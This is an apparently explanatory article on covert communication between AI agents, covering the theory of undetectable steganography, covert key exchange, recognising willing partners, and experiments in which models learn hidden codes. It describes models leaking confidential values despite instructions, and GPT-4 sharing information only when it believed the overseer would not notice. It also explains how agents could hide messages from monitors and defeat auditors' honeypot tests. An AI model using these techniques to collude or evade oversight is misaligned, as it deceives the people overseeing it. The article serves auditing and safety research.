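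The second theorem is that, among perfectly secure methods, the ones that convey the most information are exactly those whose coupling has the lowest possible joint entropy. This follows from the identity *I*(*X*; *S*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*S*) − *H*(*X*, *S*), where *X* is the encrypted message. The first two terms on the right are fixed, so a method can convey more only by reducing the third.

In this example, even the best coupling conveys only 0.24 bits, well below the ceiling of 0.72, because a receiver who reads "Tuesday works" can't be sure which bit it stands for. But Ryabko and Ryabko (2008) proved in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* that, for sources in which each symbol depends on only a limited number of earlier ones, perfectly secure methods can come as close to the ceiling as desired if the sender uses long enough blocks.

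Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, but approximations can keep the totals exact, which reduces capacity somewhat but not security. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and with speech and image models. They found that the remaining difference from honest output was no larger than the computer's rounding error, and concluded that statistical detection may have little value where Cachin's assumptions hold.

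### Undetectable by any feasible test

The coin-toss method uses up one key bit for every hidden bit, so agents that talk for a long time need a very long key. A slightly weaker standard of security avoids this. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed that a scheme should count as secure if no test that someone could feasibly run can distinguish its output from honest text.

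They define this as a game. The auditor can draw as many samples of honest text as its computing power allows. It also gets a mystery source that produces either honest text or text with hidden messages, and it can choose which messages the source has to hide. It then guesses which kind of source it has. The auditor's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "hidden" for a source that hides messages and how often it does so for an honest one. An auditor that answers "hidden" 52% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second has an advantage of 0.02. A scheme is secure if every auditor with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the key length *k* grows.

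Like Anderson's warden, this auditor lacks only the key. The sender needs only a short key, because standard cryptography can stretch a short random string into a long one that no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness.

The 2009 journal version by Hopper and colleagues proves that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for secure steganography in this sense. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is unproven, but cryptographers widely believe it. The second is the ability to draw samples of honest text, which the software behind a language model does whenever the model writes. The entropy ceiling still applies, since the proofs require honest communication to keep offering plausible alternatives.

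Unlike Cachin's perfect security, this version would fail against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The difference has no practical effect when the auditor has ordinary computing power.

### Whose text counts as honest?

All these guarantees depend on comparing the sender's text with honest text, which requires knowing the distribution of honest text. Nobody knows that distribution exactly for human writing. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* quotes Cachin saying that a perfect simulation of human text "is not feasible". Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media at Binghamton University, agrees that the real distribution is too complex to model exactly.

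Ryabko and Ryabko proved that some sources are so complicated that any perfectly secure method of hiding information in them at a steady rate needs a program whose length grows exponentially with the length of the text. They suspected that natural language was such a source. Two people can agree in advance on two letters, one meaning yes and the other no. But hiding 20 bits this way would take a collection of 1,048,576 letters, and frequent use would still be detectable because the pair would never send anything outside the collection.

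Agents' text is different, because whoever runs a language model can read its token probabilities, which give the honest distribution that Cachin needed. The 2022 result matters for conversations between agents because of this access, rather than any advance in hiding messages. But it applies only to software that can read a model's probabilities and control the choice of tokens. An agent that simply writes a reply lacks that exact control over its wording, so what agents can do unaided is a separate question.

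Honest text also changes with circumstances. An agent words things differently after an update, with new instructions or when dealing with an angry customer. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list this drift among the limits of their work and note that it makes the auditor's job harder too. Fridrich told Quanta Magazine that "everything depends on what will be typical", which seems right. A hidden message that passed perfectly for ordinary machine text would still look suspicious where everyone expected human letters, but two procurement agents are expected to sound like machines.

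The auditor often knows less than the definitions assume. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting a reference set of honest reasoning from language models is circular, because the auditor must already know which samples contain nothing hidden. Without a reliable reference set, the auditor may miss a hidden message even when the sender's imitation of ordinary text is well short of perfect.

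### What the key does

The key in the coin-toss example makes the hidden bits look random and stops the auditor from reading them. Ryabko and Ryabko show that only the random appearance is necessary for undetectability. If the hidden bits look like random noise to begin with, the sender can put them into the text without a key and leave the text's distribution unchanged. An auditor who knows the method can then extract the same bits as the receiver, but cannot tell whether they are a message or the noise that any honest text would yield.

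Most messages an agent would want to send aren't random. A yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 90% of the time will skew the wording unless the sender scrambles it first, and the sender normally needs a key to scramble it in a way that the receiver can reverse but the auditor can't. These theorems therefore don't guarantee that two agents relying on a convention without a key will go undetected. The agents may still escape notice, particularly if they use the convention only once or twice, because the auditor then has too few messages to detect a pattern. The harder practical problem is how they could come to share a key or a convention.

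### The same context on both sides

In the coin-toss example, the receiver needs only the key bit and the message. With methods based on couplings, the receiver also has to work out the probabilities the sender used. These depend on everything in the sender's context, including instructions and memory that the receiver normally can't see. If the receiver assumes the wrong context, it calculates the wrong probabilities and may recover nonsense.

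Identical contexts may not be enough either. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with random sampling turned off. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), it got 80 different replies, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with demand. The batch size affects how the computer rounds intermediate results, and a tiny change in rounding occasionally changes a token. The lab fixed the problem by modifying the software, after which all 1,000 replies were identical.

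Hardware and software can shift the honest distribution. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports a test in which a model gave its most likely number a probability of about 0.58 on two systems, one using Nvidia's software and the other Apple's. After a common setting removed the least likely answers, the probability rose to 0.80 on the Nvidia system but only to 0.68 on the Apple system. If an auditor calibrated on the Apple system and then watched an honest agent on the Nvidia system, about 130 answers would produce as much misleading evidence of a hidden message as the careless sender gave away in 20 messages. A sender that calculated its probabilities on the wrong system would leave the same kind of trace.

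In the methods that Hopper and colleagues describe, the receiver doesn't need to know the sender's probabilities, and error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message, can repair occasional misreadings. The sender only needs to be able to draw faithful samples of honest text. Hopper and colleagues call this requirement the weakest point of their constructions, since a human asked to write the same email several times can't produce truly independent versions. A language model, however, can generate independent versions of the same email.

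Hiding a message without a statistical trace can require much more computation from the sender. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that if a sender knows nothing about honest text beyond its entropy and how to sample it, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of bits hidden in each message. If each extra bit doubles the number of samples, hiding 10 bits per message instead of 1 takes about 500 times as many.

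## What the two agents must share, and how they come to share it

In the coin-toss example, the supplier's agent already knows that the choice between "Tuesday works" and "Tuesday is fine" carries a bit, that the bit concerns the buyer's limit, and which key bit to combine it with. Two agents that have never communicated know none of this. Motwani and colleagues list what a sender and a receiver must share: a set of possible hidden messages, a rule for turning each one into wording, and a rule for recovering the message from the wording. The two agents must also agree on which part of the text carries the signal, since a receiver that checks only the greeting will miss a signal in the date.

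Methods that leave no statistical trace also require both agents to know the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The agents must also share cryptographic material, such as a one-time pad or a generator of random-looking bits. A simple convention requires neither, so agents could more easily arrive at one without planning to.

The agents must also settle what the hidden conversation is about. A buyer's agent may know hundreds of things that its buyer would rather keep private. Schroeder de Witt argues that the agents can settle this from common knowledge about the world, without using any of the hidden channel's capacity, because both can work out which fact matters most. In a negotiation over price, the buyer's limit is the obvious candidate. The $10,000 threshold is less obvious, and two agents might well guess different figures.

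### A key agreed beforehand

Research on hidden messages traditionally assumes that the parties exchange a key beforehand, as the prisoners do in *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*. Agents from two different companies usually need someone or something to supply the key.

A person could write the same key into both agents' instructions. The agents would then be carrying out a human plan, and each operator could read the key in its own agent's instructions. Operators could also read the key if the agents had exchanged it at an earlier meeting and saved it in their memories. An operator that searches its own agent's files for an unexplained random string has a fair chance of finding the key.

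A key could also sit in the model's weights. Motwani and colleagues distinguish an agent's local knowledge, which is in its input, from its global knowledge, which is in its parameters. Global knowledge is much harder to inspect because the parameters don't store facts as readable text. But every copy of the model would hold the same key, so an auditor with its own copy might be able to extract it. Thousands of pairs of agents would also use the same random string, and reusing a one-time pad in this way gives senders away.

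### A key agreed in the open

Two parties can also create a key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. Diffie and Hellman published the standard method in 1976. Suppose they openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One party picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. The other picks 15 and sends the remainder when 5^15 is divided by 23, which is 19. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. Both 19^6 and 8^15 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 23, so 2 is their shared key.

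The eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 but needs the 6 or the 15 to calculate the key. With numbers this small, it can find one of them by trying every possibility, but nobody knows a feasible way to do that on an ordinary computer, by any method, once the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

This exchange protects the key but is easy to notice, because two agents arranging a delivery have no reason to send each other enormous numbers. In *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (2026), Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that two agents with no shared secret can agree on a key, and then hold a hidden conversation, through messages that no feasible test can distinguish from honest ones. FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists the paper in its *Accepted Papers* (2026).

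The result means that agents from two companies don't need a prior meeting like the one Simmons's prisoners had. The lack of such a meeting had been the most reassuring difference between the two cases. Schroeder de Witt cites the result as one reason to believe that capable agents could build practically undetectable channels, but limits this claim to monitors that only read messages, and notes that agents without a shared key need enough entropy in their messages. An auditor that can also alter messages has more options. For example, if an ordinary key exchange doesn't check identity, an auditor that carries the messages can substitute its own numbers and agree on a separate key with each side.

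Both agents also have to run the same method. The method can be public, but each agent still has to find out whether the other is using it.

### Finding out whether the other agent is taking part

An agent that proposes a hidden conversation to an honest partner reveals its intent, and the partner may report it. Hiding the proposal doesn't help if the partner knows how to read it. Each agent would therefore prefer the other to propose first.

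Von Ahn, Hopper and Langford (2005), in *Covert Two-Party Computation*, approached this problem through cryptography. Secure computation already let two people combine private inputs and learn only the result. The usual example is two people who want to find out whether they are attracted to each other without revealing an attraction that isn't mutual. But von Ahn and colleagues point out that anyone who suggests running such a protocol has already shown some interest.

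In their more dramatic example, two undercover agents, one from the CIA and one from Mossad, have separately infiltrated the same terrorist cell. The agents want to work together, but hinting at this to a real member of the cell would probably be fatal.

Covert computation hides the protocol inside ordinary messages and gives three guarantees:

- An outsider cannot tell whether the two parties are running the protocol or just talking.
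- If both take part and the result is one that they have marked as interesting, such as "we are allies", the protocol reveals it.
- Otherwise, neither party can tell whether the other took part at all.

The third guarantee is the difficult one, because hiding the messages of a standard secure computation in ordinary text conceals them only from outsiders. A participant would extract its partner's hidden messages, see that they made sense as steps of the protocol, and know immediately that the partner was taking part. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore make the steps look like random bits even to the other participant. Text with no hidden messages yields the same kind of noise, so a participant can learn whether its partner took part only from the final result.

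Everything a participant sees before the final step must be computationally indistinguishable from what it would have seen if its partner had been writing ordinary messages. After the final step, the participant can tell the difference only to the extent that the result differs from random bits.

The agents still have to know when to start. Von Ahn and colleagues show that this needs no private arrangement, because the published description of the protocol can include a rule, such as starting with the first message after 5 pm. An interested agent follows the rule, while an uninterested one writes its next message as usual. The published description can also specify the calculation and each side's part in it.

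An agent could still feign interest to learn the other's answer. In the simplest version of the protocol, only one side receives the result, so that side can pretend without exposing itself. A more elaborate version gives both sides the result at roughly the same time, so the other side also learns the pretender's answer.

Goyal and Jain noted in *On the Round Complexity of Covert Computation* that every such protocol known when they wrote required a large number of rounds. Two agents that settle a delivery in four messages would exchange too few to complete one. The spies also need a way to identify themselves. In the 2005 scheme, they use signed credentials that their agencies have already issued. An AI agent looking for allies would need a credential that other agents could check, or some reason to regard any agent that runs the protocol as an ally.

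If agents could recognise each other in this way, auditors would lose a useful test, in which an auditor poses as a willing partner to see whether an agent responds. Schroeder de Witt argues that the test stops working once agents can authenticate their messages, because the auditor can no longer pass as a genuine counterpart.

### Shared expectations

Two people can sometimes coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged nothing beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is a better choice than 11:20 only because each person expects the other to think of it. Such an answer is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

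Copies of the same language model should be good at this, because they have the same training and tend to prefer the same answers. If each copy independently picks option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that two copies match is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ².

Two copies of a model choosing evenly among 30 numbers would match one time in 30. If the model picks one number 70% of the time and spreads its other choices thinly over the rest, two copies match about 49% of the time. Chat models' predictability therefore makes it easier for them to agree on a convention, even though it leaves them little room to hide information.

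Motwani and colleagues measured how often two copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023, made the same choice. When asked for a random integer, the copies gave the same one about half the time. They chose the same simple scheme for encoding and decoding a message about 56% of the time, but agreed on a complex scheme only about 16% of the time, so roughly five out of six pairs would have misread each other.

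Later models do much better in some settings. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The researchers asked separate copies, some as senders and some as receivers, to match four values with four sentences, and told them that the aim was to coordinate. From the answers, they built one code that both roles favoured and another that conflicted with both roles' expectations. They then made the sender use one of these codes and measured how well a fresh receiver guessed the values before receiving any feedback. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

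| Sentences about | Agreement when asked separately | First guesses, favoured code | First guesses, conflicting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Time of day | 82% | 97% | 0% |
| Compass directions | 100% | 59% | 19% |
| A site inspection | 65% | 25% | 31% |

The weather sentences run from a clear sky to a severe thunderstorm, and both roles numbered them in that order. When the code conflicted with that order, expecting it made every guess wrong. In the compass case, the two roles agreed completely when questioned separately but reached only 59% accuracy in the game, so such agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The inspection sentences have no natural order, and expectations gave the receiver no initial advantage.

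A natural order can be very slight. In another test, two Sol agents had to match 64 values with 64 sentences that differed only in a meaningless tag, such as "tqnzqvji", so each choice of sentence could convey 6 bits. Before any interaction, the receiver guessed correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 1.6% expected by chance, though the result rests on only 32 guesses. Dineen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have used alphabetical order.

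Both agents saw the same list of sentences and knew they were supposed to coordinate. Agents doing ordinary work have no such list, and each reads its own instructions and memory. Focal points are also hard to keep secret, because if two copies of a model can independently work out the same code, an auditor can give a third copy the same task and see what it picks. A convention that only the two agents could know has to come from something the auditor doesn't have.

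### Learning a code from one bit of feedback

Agents can learn from experience what a phrase signals. Suppose the buyer's agent negotiates with the same supplier's agent every week. If the supplier's agent notices that the buyer's agent tends to say "Tuesday works" before quickly accepting a high price, it may begin to treat the phrase as a sign that the buyer's price limit is high.

Researchers have long known that agents trained together can invent signals. Dineen and colleagues tested whether agents could do so with fixed weights and instructions, no code to start from and no chance to discuss one. In their main game, a sender sees a private value from 0 to 3 and is told to keep it confidential. It then picks one of four equally faithful summaries of the same inspection report, such as "The walkthrough was closed with nothing outstanding." The receiver reads the summary and guesses the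 value. Both agents then learn only whether the guess was right.

The researchers told the agents to maximise the team's score but didn't tell them how it was calculated. They also shuffled the list of summaries every round so that the agents could not use a summary's position as the code. The receiver never saw the value, even after a wrong guess, and in this game the sender never saw the receiver's guess. No monitor read the messages.

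Nine pairings of models each played 15 games of 24 rounds. The researchers then tested each pairing on 16 more cases per game, without further learning. Six pairings beat chance. The best, with Sol in both roles, identified the value 95% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Three pairings failed to beat chance. In one of these, Sol sent messages to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which made the same guess in every final test. When the roles were reversed, Sol interpreted Sonnet's messages with accuracy well above chance. Sending and receiving evidently require different abilities. In two pairings with Claude Opus 5 as the receiver, calls to the model failed in every final test, so those games provide no evidence of whether Opus could have learned.

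The task requires little learning. Four values can be matched with four summaries in 24 ways, so if all 24 codes are equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 4.6 bits of information. Dineen and colleagues calculated that if the sender keeps to one code, a receiver that always makes the most likely guess will average about 97% accuracy after eight rounds. In one set of games, pairs of Sol agents had reached 54% by then. They were slower partly because a real sender can change its code while the receiver is still learning it.

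To separate failures of sending from failures of receiving, Dineen and colleagues use two quantities. Let *q*(*m*|*s*) be the probability that the sender picks summary *m* for value *s*, and *r*(*s*|*m*) the probability that the receiver guesses *s* after reading *m*. With *K* equally likely values, the pair's accuracy is

*J* = (1/*K*) × the sum of *q*(*m*|*s*) × *r*(*s*|*m*) over all values and summaries.

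The best accuracy that any receiver could achieve with this sender is

*V* = (1/*K*) × the sum, over all summaries, of the largest *q*(*m*|*s*).

Suppose a buyer's agent follows the Tuesday convention 90% of the time, with limits above and below $10,000 equally common, but the supplier's agent swaps the meanings of the two phrases. Then *V* is 0.9, but *J* is only 0.1 because of the receiver's error.

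Early in the games between Sonnet and Sol, some messages were also informative before the receiver had learned to read them. The researchers worked out each game's code from its final messages and used it to decode messages from round four. They identified the values about 10 percentage points more accurately than the receiver had at the time.

#### What feedback and memory contribute

Further experiments removed one ingredient at a time. Each comparison had its own set of games, so the figures for unchanged games differ.

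| Change | Sender and receiver | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the sender's history | Sol and Sol | 95% | 39% |
| Clear the receiver's history | Sol and Sol | 95% | 25% |
| Stop feedback after round 8 | Sol and Sol | 88% | 58% |
| Give no feedback at all | Sonnet and Sol | 65% | 25% |
| Replace feedback with scores from earlier rounds | Sonnet and Sol | 53% | 24% |

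Without truthful feedback, the Sonnet and Sol pairs never rose above chance. The Sol pairs that lost feedback after round 8 stayed at roughly the same accuracy (54%), even though they kept exchanging messages.

A receiver without a history guessed 0 in 319 of 320 final tests. A sender without a history did slightly better because it was consistent for value 0, picking the sentence about the walkthrough in 79 of 80 tests. A receiver with a history could learn what that sentence meant. For values 1 to 3, the sender usually picked whichever summary had that number beside it in the shuffled list, so the wording kept changing and the receiver had no pattern to learn.

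Existing expectations can speed up learning or slow it down. When the researchers fixed the sender to a weather code that conflicted with the receiver's expectations, feedback corrected the receiver by round eight. With 16 sentences and a conflicting code, accuracy rose from 3% to 69% over 24 rounds. With 64 sentences, it rose only from 0% to 3%, because the receiver saw 24 of them during play and did not work out the rest.

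The codes that agents learned were largely private to each pair. When a Sol receiver reading Sonnet's messages got the history of a different game in place of its own, its accuracy fell from 65% to 33%. This fits Schroeder de Witt's argument that a cooperative task usually has many equally good conventions, and that chance events early in learning determine which one the agents adopt. An outsider who can't rerun the learning process generally can't predict the result. A third copy of Sol could probably guess the weather code, but it would have little chance of working out a learned code without the pair's history.

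#### How far the game resembles ordinary work

The recognition problem hardly arises in this game. Neither agent has to announce itself or trust the other, because both can tell from a run of correct guesses that their messages are getting through.

Dineen and colleagues argue that ordinary collaboration provides the same conditions, since agents keep their earlier exchanges and find out whether a joint task succeeded. This is broadly true, but the feedback in their game was unusually helpful. It arrived every round and depended only on whether the receiver had recovered the secret. A supplier's agent that closes a deal learns much less about the buyer's limit, because the deal also depended on the price, the delivery date and the buyer's other offers. The game also repeated one report and the same four values for 24 rounds. Agents in real work would probably need many more exchanges to settle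 on a shared code, and some might never do so.

The agents do not need a fixed list of summaries. In a version where senders wrote their own updates about a security incident and a monitor screened every message, pairs of Sol agents reached 98.8% after 60 rounds.

### Rewards that favour hidden signals

Developers routinely train agents or rewrite their instructions to make them score better, and either method can produce a convention that nobody requested. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (first released in 2024, published in 2025), Mathew, Matthews and colleagues found that their agents developed hidden signalling because the reward was badly specified.

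Dineen and colleagues describe two routes that Mathew and colleagues used. One was ordinary training, which changes a model's weights. In the other, the acting agents' weights stayed fixed while separate "learner" models read batches of labelled results and rewrote the agents' instructions, and collusion emerged because it served the agents' task.

For example, suppose a company trains the two agents in the delivery example to close deals quickly and penalises any message that openly mentions the buyer's limit. Nothing in the reward refers to codes. But a negotiation goes faster if the supplier's agent has some idea of the limit, so wording that correlates with it even slightly will earn a slightly higher reward on average. Training reinforces that wording, and the correlation can grow gradually. Because the penalty applies only to open mentions, the company may have made hidden signalling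 more likely by trying to protect the buyer.

The learners had an advantage over the agents in Dineen and colleagues' game, because they worked from labelled batches and could change both agents' instructions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what two independent agents could work out between themselves than about what could happen when one company controls both agents and optimises them together. Many companies already use one model to improve another's instructions, and a person who checks only the final score could easily miss how the new instructions have changed the agents' behaviour.

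### Ability, incentive and intent

Reports of agents "learning to collude" can conflate three claims: that the agents can establish and use a code (ability), that they score better if they do (incentive), and that an agent chooses its wording to hide something from the auditor (intent). An agent can have any one of these without the other two.

The theorems on key exchange and covert computation concern what programs can do if they follow a precise procedure. They show what an auditor can't rule out in principle, but not that a language model would carry out such a procedure unaided or have any reason to. The focal-point tests measured one part of a model's ability, settling on the same code as its partner. The researchers asked the models to coordinate, so the tests didn't measure incentive or intent.

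Dineen and colleagues' main game shows ability more fully, because the agents both formed a code and used it. The researchers supplied the incentive by making the team's score depend on recovering the secret, but they also told the sender to keep it. The instruction's failure to prevent the leak matters in practice, but it is weaker evidence of the sender's motives. A sender that repeated whatever had scored well would have produced the same messages without planning to disclose the secret. Its habit of picking the summary numbered 2 when the secret value was 2 might have been an attempt to signal or a convenient way to choose among four equally good summaries.

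Mathew and colleagues' result is mainly about incentives. A badly specified reward was enough to produce hidden signalling, and the process that adjusted the agents also gave them much of the ability to signal, so the result can be explained without assuming intent.

Motwani and colleagues' investment example is the closest any of this work comes to showing intent. GPT-4 refused to share the confidential information until it had reason to think the overseer wouldn't notice. We would expect an agent that means to deceive to act differently depending on what the overseer can see. But the researchers had told the model about the overseer and supplied the shared knowledge it used, and the other party was a person rather than a second agent. A game like Dineen and colleagues' would provide better evidence if the researchers changed only what the agents believed about the auditor. If the agents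 signalled openly when they thought nobody was reading and switched to a hidden code when they thought somebody was, habit and reward for the task alone would be much less convincing explanations.

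## Writing a hidden message and reading one are different skills

How well two agents communicate can depend heavily on which one is writing. In Dineen and colleagues' security task, GPT-5.6 Sol read all the updates. It almost always identified the secret when another copy of Sol wrote them, but only 22% of the time, about chance, when Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, wrote them.

### What each agent has to do

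The sender has to write a text that carries the hidden message and also works as an ordinary reply. Suppose the supplier's agent wants to hide the word "yes" in the first letters of its sentences. It might write, "Your order is ready. Expect it on Tuesday. Somebody should be there to sign for it." These sentences have to begin with Y, E and S while still answering the buyer's question and sounding natural. A 15-letter phrase would take 15 sentences, which is more than a reply about a delivery usually needs.

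The receiver works in three steps. It finds the features that carry the signal, in this case the first letters. It then extracts the symbols by noting each letter in order. Finally, it rebuilds the message from the symbols, which is trivial here because the letters spell the message. If the sender had first converted "yes" into 24 binary digits, the receiver would have to convert them back.

Writing and reading are more closely linked when special software hides the message. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), most methods that generate a cover text require the sender and receiver to have the same model and access to its internals, so that the receiver's program can retrace the sender's steps. A language model that follows an encoding rule stated in plain English may apply it badly or in a way its partner doesn't expect.

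### One score for two jobs

Researchers usually measure end-to-end recovery, meaning how often the receiver's answer matches the message given to the sender. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that a failure on this measure can occur either because the sender never got the message into the text or because the receiver missed a message that was there.

The risk depends heavily on whether the sender or the receiver causes most of the failures. Suppose a sender hides its message correctly 90% of the time and the receiver can read 20% of correctly hidden messages. The pair succeeds 18% of the time, as does a pair with a 20% sender and a 90% receiver. Replacing the first pair's receiver with one that reads 90% would raise the success rate to 81%, but even a perfect receiver would raise the second pair's rate only to 20%.

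This ambiguity affects earlier work. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could pass hidden messages, with and without a supplied encoding scheme, and whether they could reason in code. They also tested whether a monitor noticed. They counted a message-passing attempt as a failure whenever the receiver couldn't reconstruct the original, so a low score could reflect weak sending, weak reading or both.

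Motwani and colleagues tested several abilities separately, but they scored skill with ciphers by whether a message came back unchanged after being encoded and decoded. A message can come back unchanged even when both steps are wrong. For example, if a model shifts every letter by four places instead of three, then shifts them back by four, it recovers the original message.

### Checking the text itself

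To separate the roles, Tailor and colleagues gave each sender an ordinary question to answer, a phrase to hide and an encoding rule. The phrases came from Zolkowski and colleagues' study and had one to four words and at most 20 characters. The receiver got the question, the sender's answer and the rule, and was told that the hidden message was a short phrase.

Two of the six rules put the phrase's letters at the start of sentences. The other four converted the phrase into different symbols. Three of these used binary, hexadecimal and Base64, which are standard ways for computers to represent data, and the fourth replaced each letter with a fixed substitute. Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash, all smaller than their developers' best models, each wrote 400 texts under each rule, for a total of 7,200. Each model then tried to read its own texts.

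A separate program, the verifier, took the phrase as input and checked whether any procedure on a fixed list could extract it from the text. The verifier didn't use the receiver's answer, so it could find messages the receiver had missed.

| Model | Phrases the receiver recovered | Of these, verifier also found | Of these, written openly in the text | Of these, unexplained | Verifier found, receiver missed |
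|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1,411 | 1,052 | 12 | 347 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,270 | 1,168 | 1 | 101 | 26 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 2,140 | 1,641 | 1 | 498 | 62 |
| Total | 4,821 | 3,861 | 14 | 946 | 168 |

In 168 texts, about 7% of the receivers' 2,369 failures, the message was present and the receiver missed it. In most of the rest, the verifier found no message either, which suggests that senders caused many of the failures. But the verifier can detect only a limited number of patterns, so the receivers may have missed more than 168 messages.

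One rule placed a letter in every other sentence, so a phrase of *n* letters needed at least 2*n* − 1 sentences. As the sender, GPT-5.4-mini followed this rule completely in 17 of 400 texts, and 337 of the 400 were too short. Under the easier rule, which used every sentence, it put the right letter in 78% of the required places but completed the phrase in only 210 of 400 texts.

A further evaluation, with six models and eight rules, shows how a single score can be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini produced 382 unsuccessful texts under the every-other-sentence rule. The receiver returned the intended phrase for 19 of them and exactly what the letters spelled for 287. It had read those 287 correctly, but they would all be counted as failures in an end-to-end score, with no indication that the sender was at fault. By contrast, Llama3.1-8B, a small open model, placed the letters correctly in about a fifth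 of its texts under the every-sentence rule, but couldn't read any of the 82 that didn't also contain the phrase openly.

### Patterns that nobody specified

The binary rule required senders to turn each character into eight binary digits, but it didn't specify how the digits should appear in the text. The verifier originally looked for literal zeros and ones. It found no hidden phrases in Gemini-3.5-Flash's 400 texts under this rule, but Gemini recovered 331 of the phrases.

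Tailor and colleagues found that many of the texts encoded the digits in word lengths, with an even length for 0 and an odd length for 1. For example, "Tuesday works" has word lengths of 7 and 5, which gives 11, while "Tuesday is fine" has lengths of 7, 2 and 4, which gives 100. Other texts used the first letters of words.

The researchers added six procedures for patterns like these and reran the verifier on all the texts. It found the phrase in 706 more texts, 675 of them written by Gemini. The match was exact in 507 of the 706. The other 199 matched only when the verifier ignored differences such as missing spaces.

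These additions reversed the ranking of the senders. With the original procedures, GPT-5.4-mini came first, with a verifiable phrase in 49.4% of its texts, and Gemini came last with 42.8%. With the extra procedures applied to the same texts, Gemini rose to 71.0% while GPT-5.4-mini barely changed. An auditor that checks transcripts against a list of known tricks could easily underestimate a sender in the same way.

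A program that tries enough ways of reading a text might find a phrase by luck. To test this, the researchers paired 1,500 texts with phrases that the senders hadn't been asked to hide, and the new procedures found none of them. Zero matches in 1,500 attempts suggests that the rate of lucky matches is below about 0.2%, or at most about 14 in 7,200 texts, so luck is a poor explanation for the 706.

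### What the verifier cannot show

A text may contain a message even when the verifier finds nothing. Receivers recovered 946 phrases that the verifier couldn't find and that the text didn't state openly. Some of these texts may use patterns that nobody has identified. In others, the sender may have hidden most of the phrase correctly and the receiver filled in the rest. Under the two sentence rules, receivers recovered the phrase in 294 texts where the sender had misplaced or left out at least one letter.

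When the verifier does find a phrase, this shows that somebody could reconstruct it from the text, but not that the sender deliberately chose the pattern that encodes it or that the receiver used that pattern to read it. The intention to hide something came from the researchers' instructions. An auditor who found a secret in the word lengths of a real business message would have good evidence that the wording depended on the secret, but would need other evidence that the agent meant to reveal it.

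The verifier also starts with the hidden phrase, which an ordinary auditor wouldn't have. It can confirm that a particular message is present, but it can't search a transcript for an unknown one. The researchers treat the 706 findings as exploratory because they designed the six extra procedures after looking at these texts.

### Three receivers, the same texts

The clearest evidence that reading is a separate skill comes from Tailor and colleagues, who gave each model the same 158 texts and the same rule. Each text had a phrase encoded in its word lengths. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 of the phrases, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one.

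Gemini had written 153 of these texts, so it may have been unusually good at reading its own habits. The result is not a general ranking of receivers, but it shows that the two weaker scores are almost no evidence of whether the messages were there.

The weaker receivers could decode symbols when they could see them. On texts that contained literal Base64 strings, all three models recovered at least 86 of 87 phrases, and on literal hexadecimal at least 53 of 56. To find the source of the difficulty, the researchers gave the two weaker receivers different kinds of help with 72 of Gemini's texts, which covered all six of the newly identified patterns.

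| Task, out of 72 texts | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the phrase with the original instructions | 5 | 16 |
| Recover the phrase with the pattern explained | 57 | 30 |
| Extract the exact symbols with the pattern explained | 31 | 29 |
| Rebuild the exact phrase from the correct symbols | 56 | 72 |

Claude-Haiku-4.5 mostly needed to know where to look, and an explanation of the pattern raised its score from 5 to 57. The same explanation helped GPT-5.4-mini much less. It could rebuild every phrase from the correct symbols but often failed to extract them. (The explanation also marked the part of the text that carried the phrase, so the receivers had less searching to do than they would in practice.)

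Word lengths were especially difficult to read. Neither model extracted the exact symbols from any of the 12 texts that used them. When given the correct symbols, GPT-5.4-mini rebuilt all 12 phrases and Claude-Haiku-4.5 rebuilt 11. A 12-character phrase takes 96 words, so a receiver that judges each word correctly 99% of the time will get all 96 right in about 38% of attempts. At 95% accuracy per word, it will almost never succeed.

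This obstacle may not last, because counting letters is easy for an ordinary program and many agents can run code. Tailor and colleagues cite work by Rippin and colleagues showing that access to tools can help agents carry out more sophisticated schemes.

### Guessing and reading

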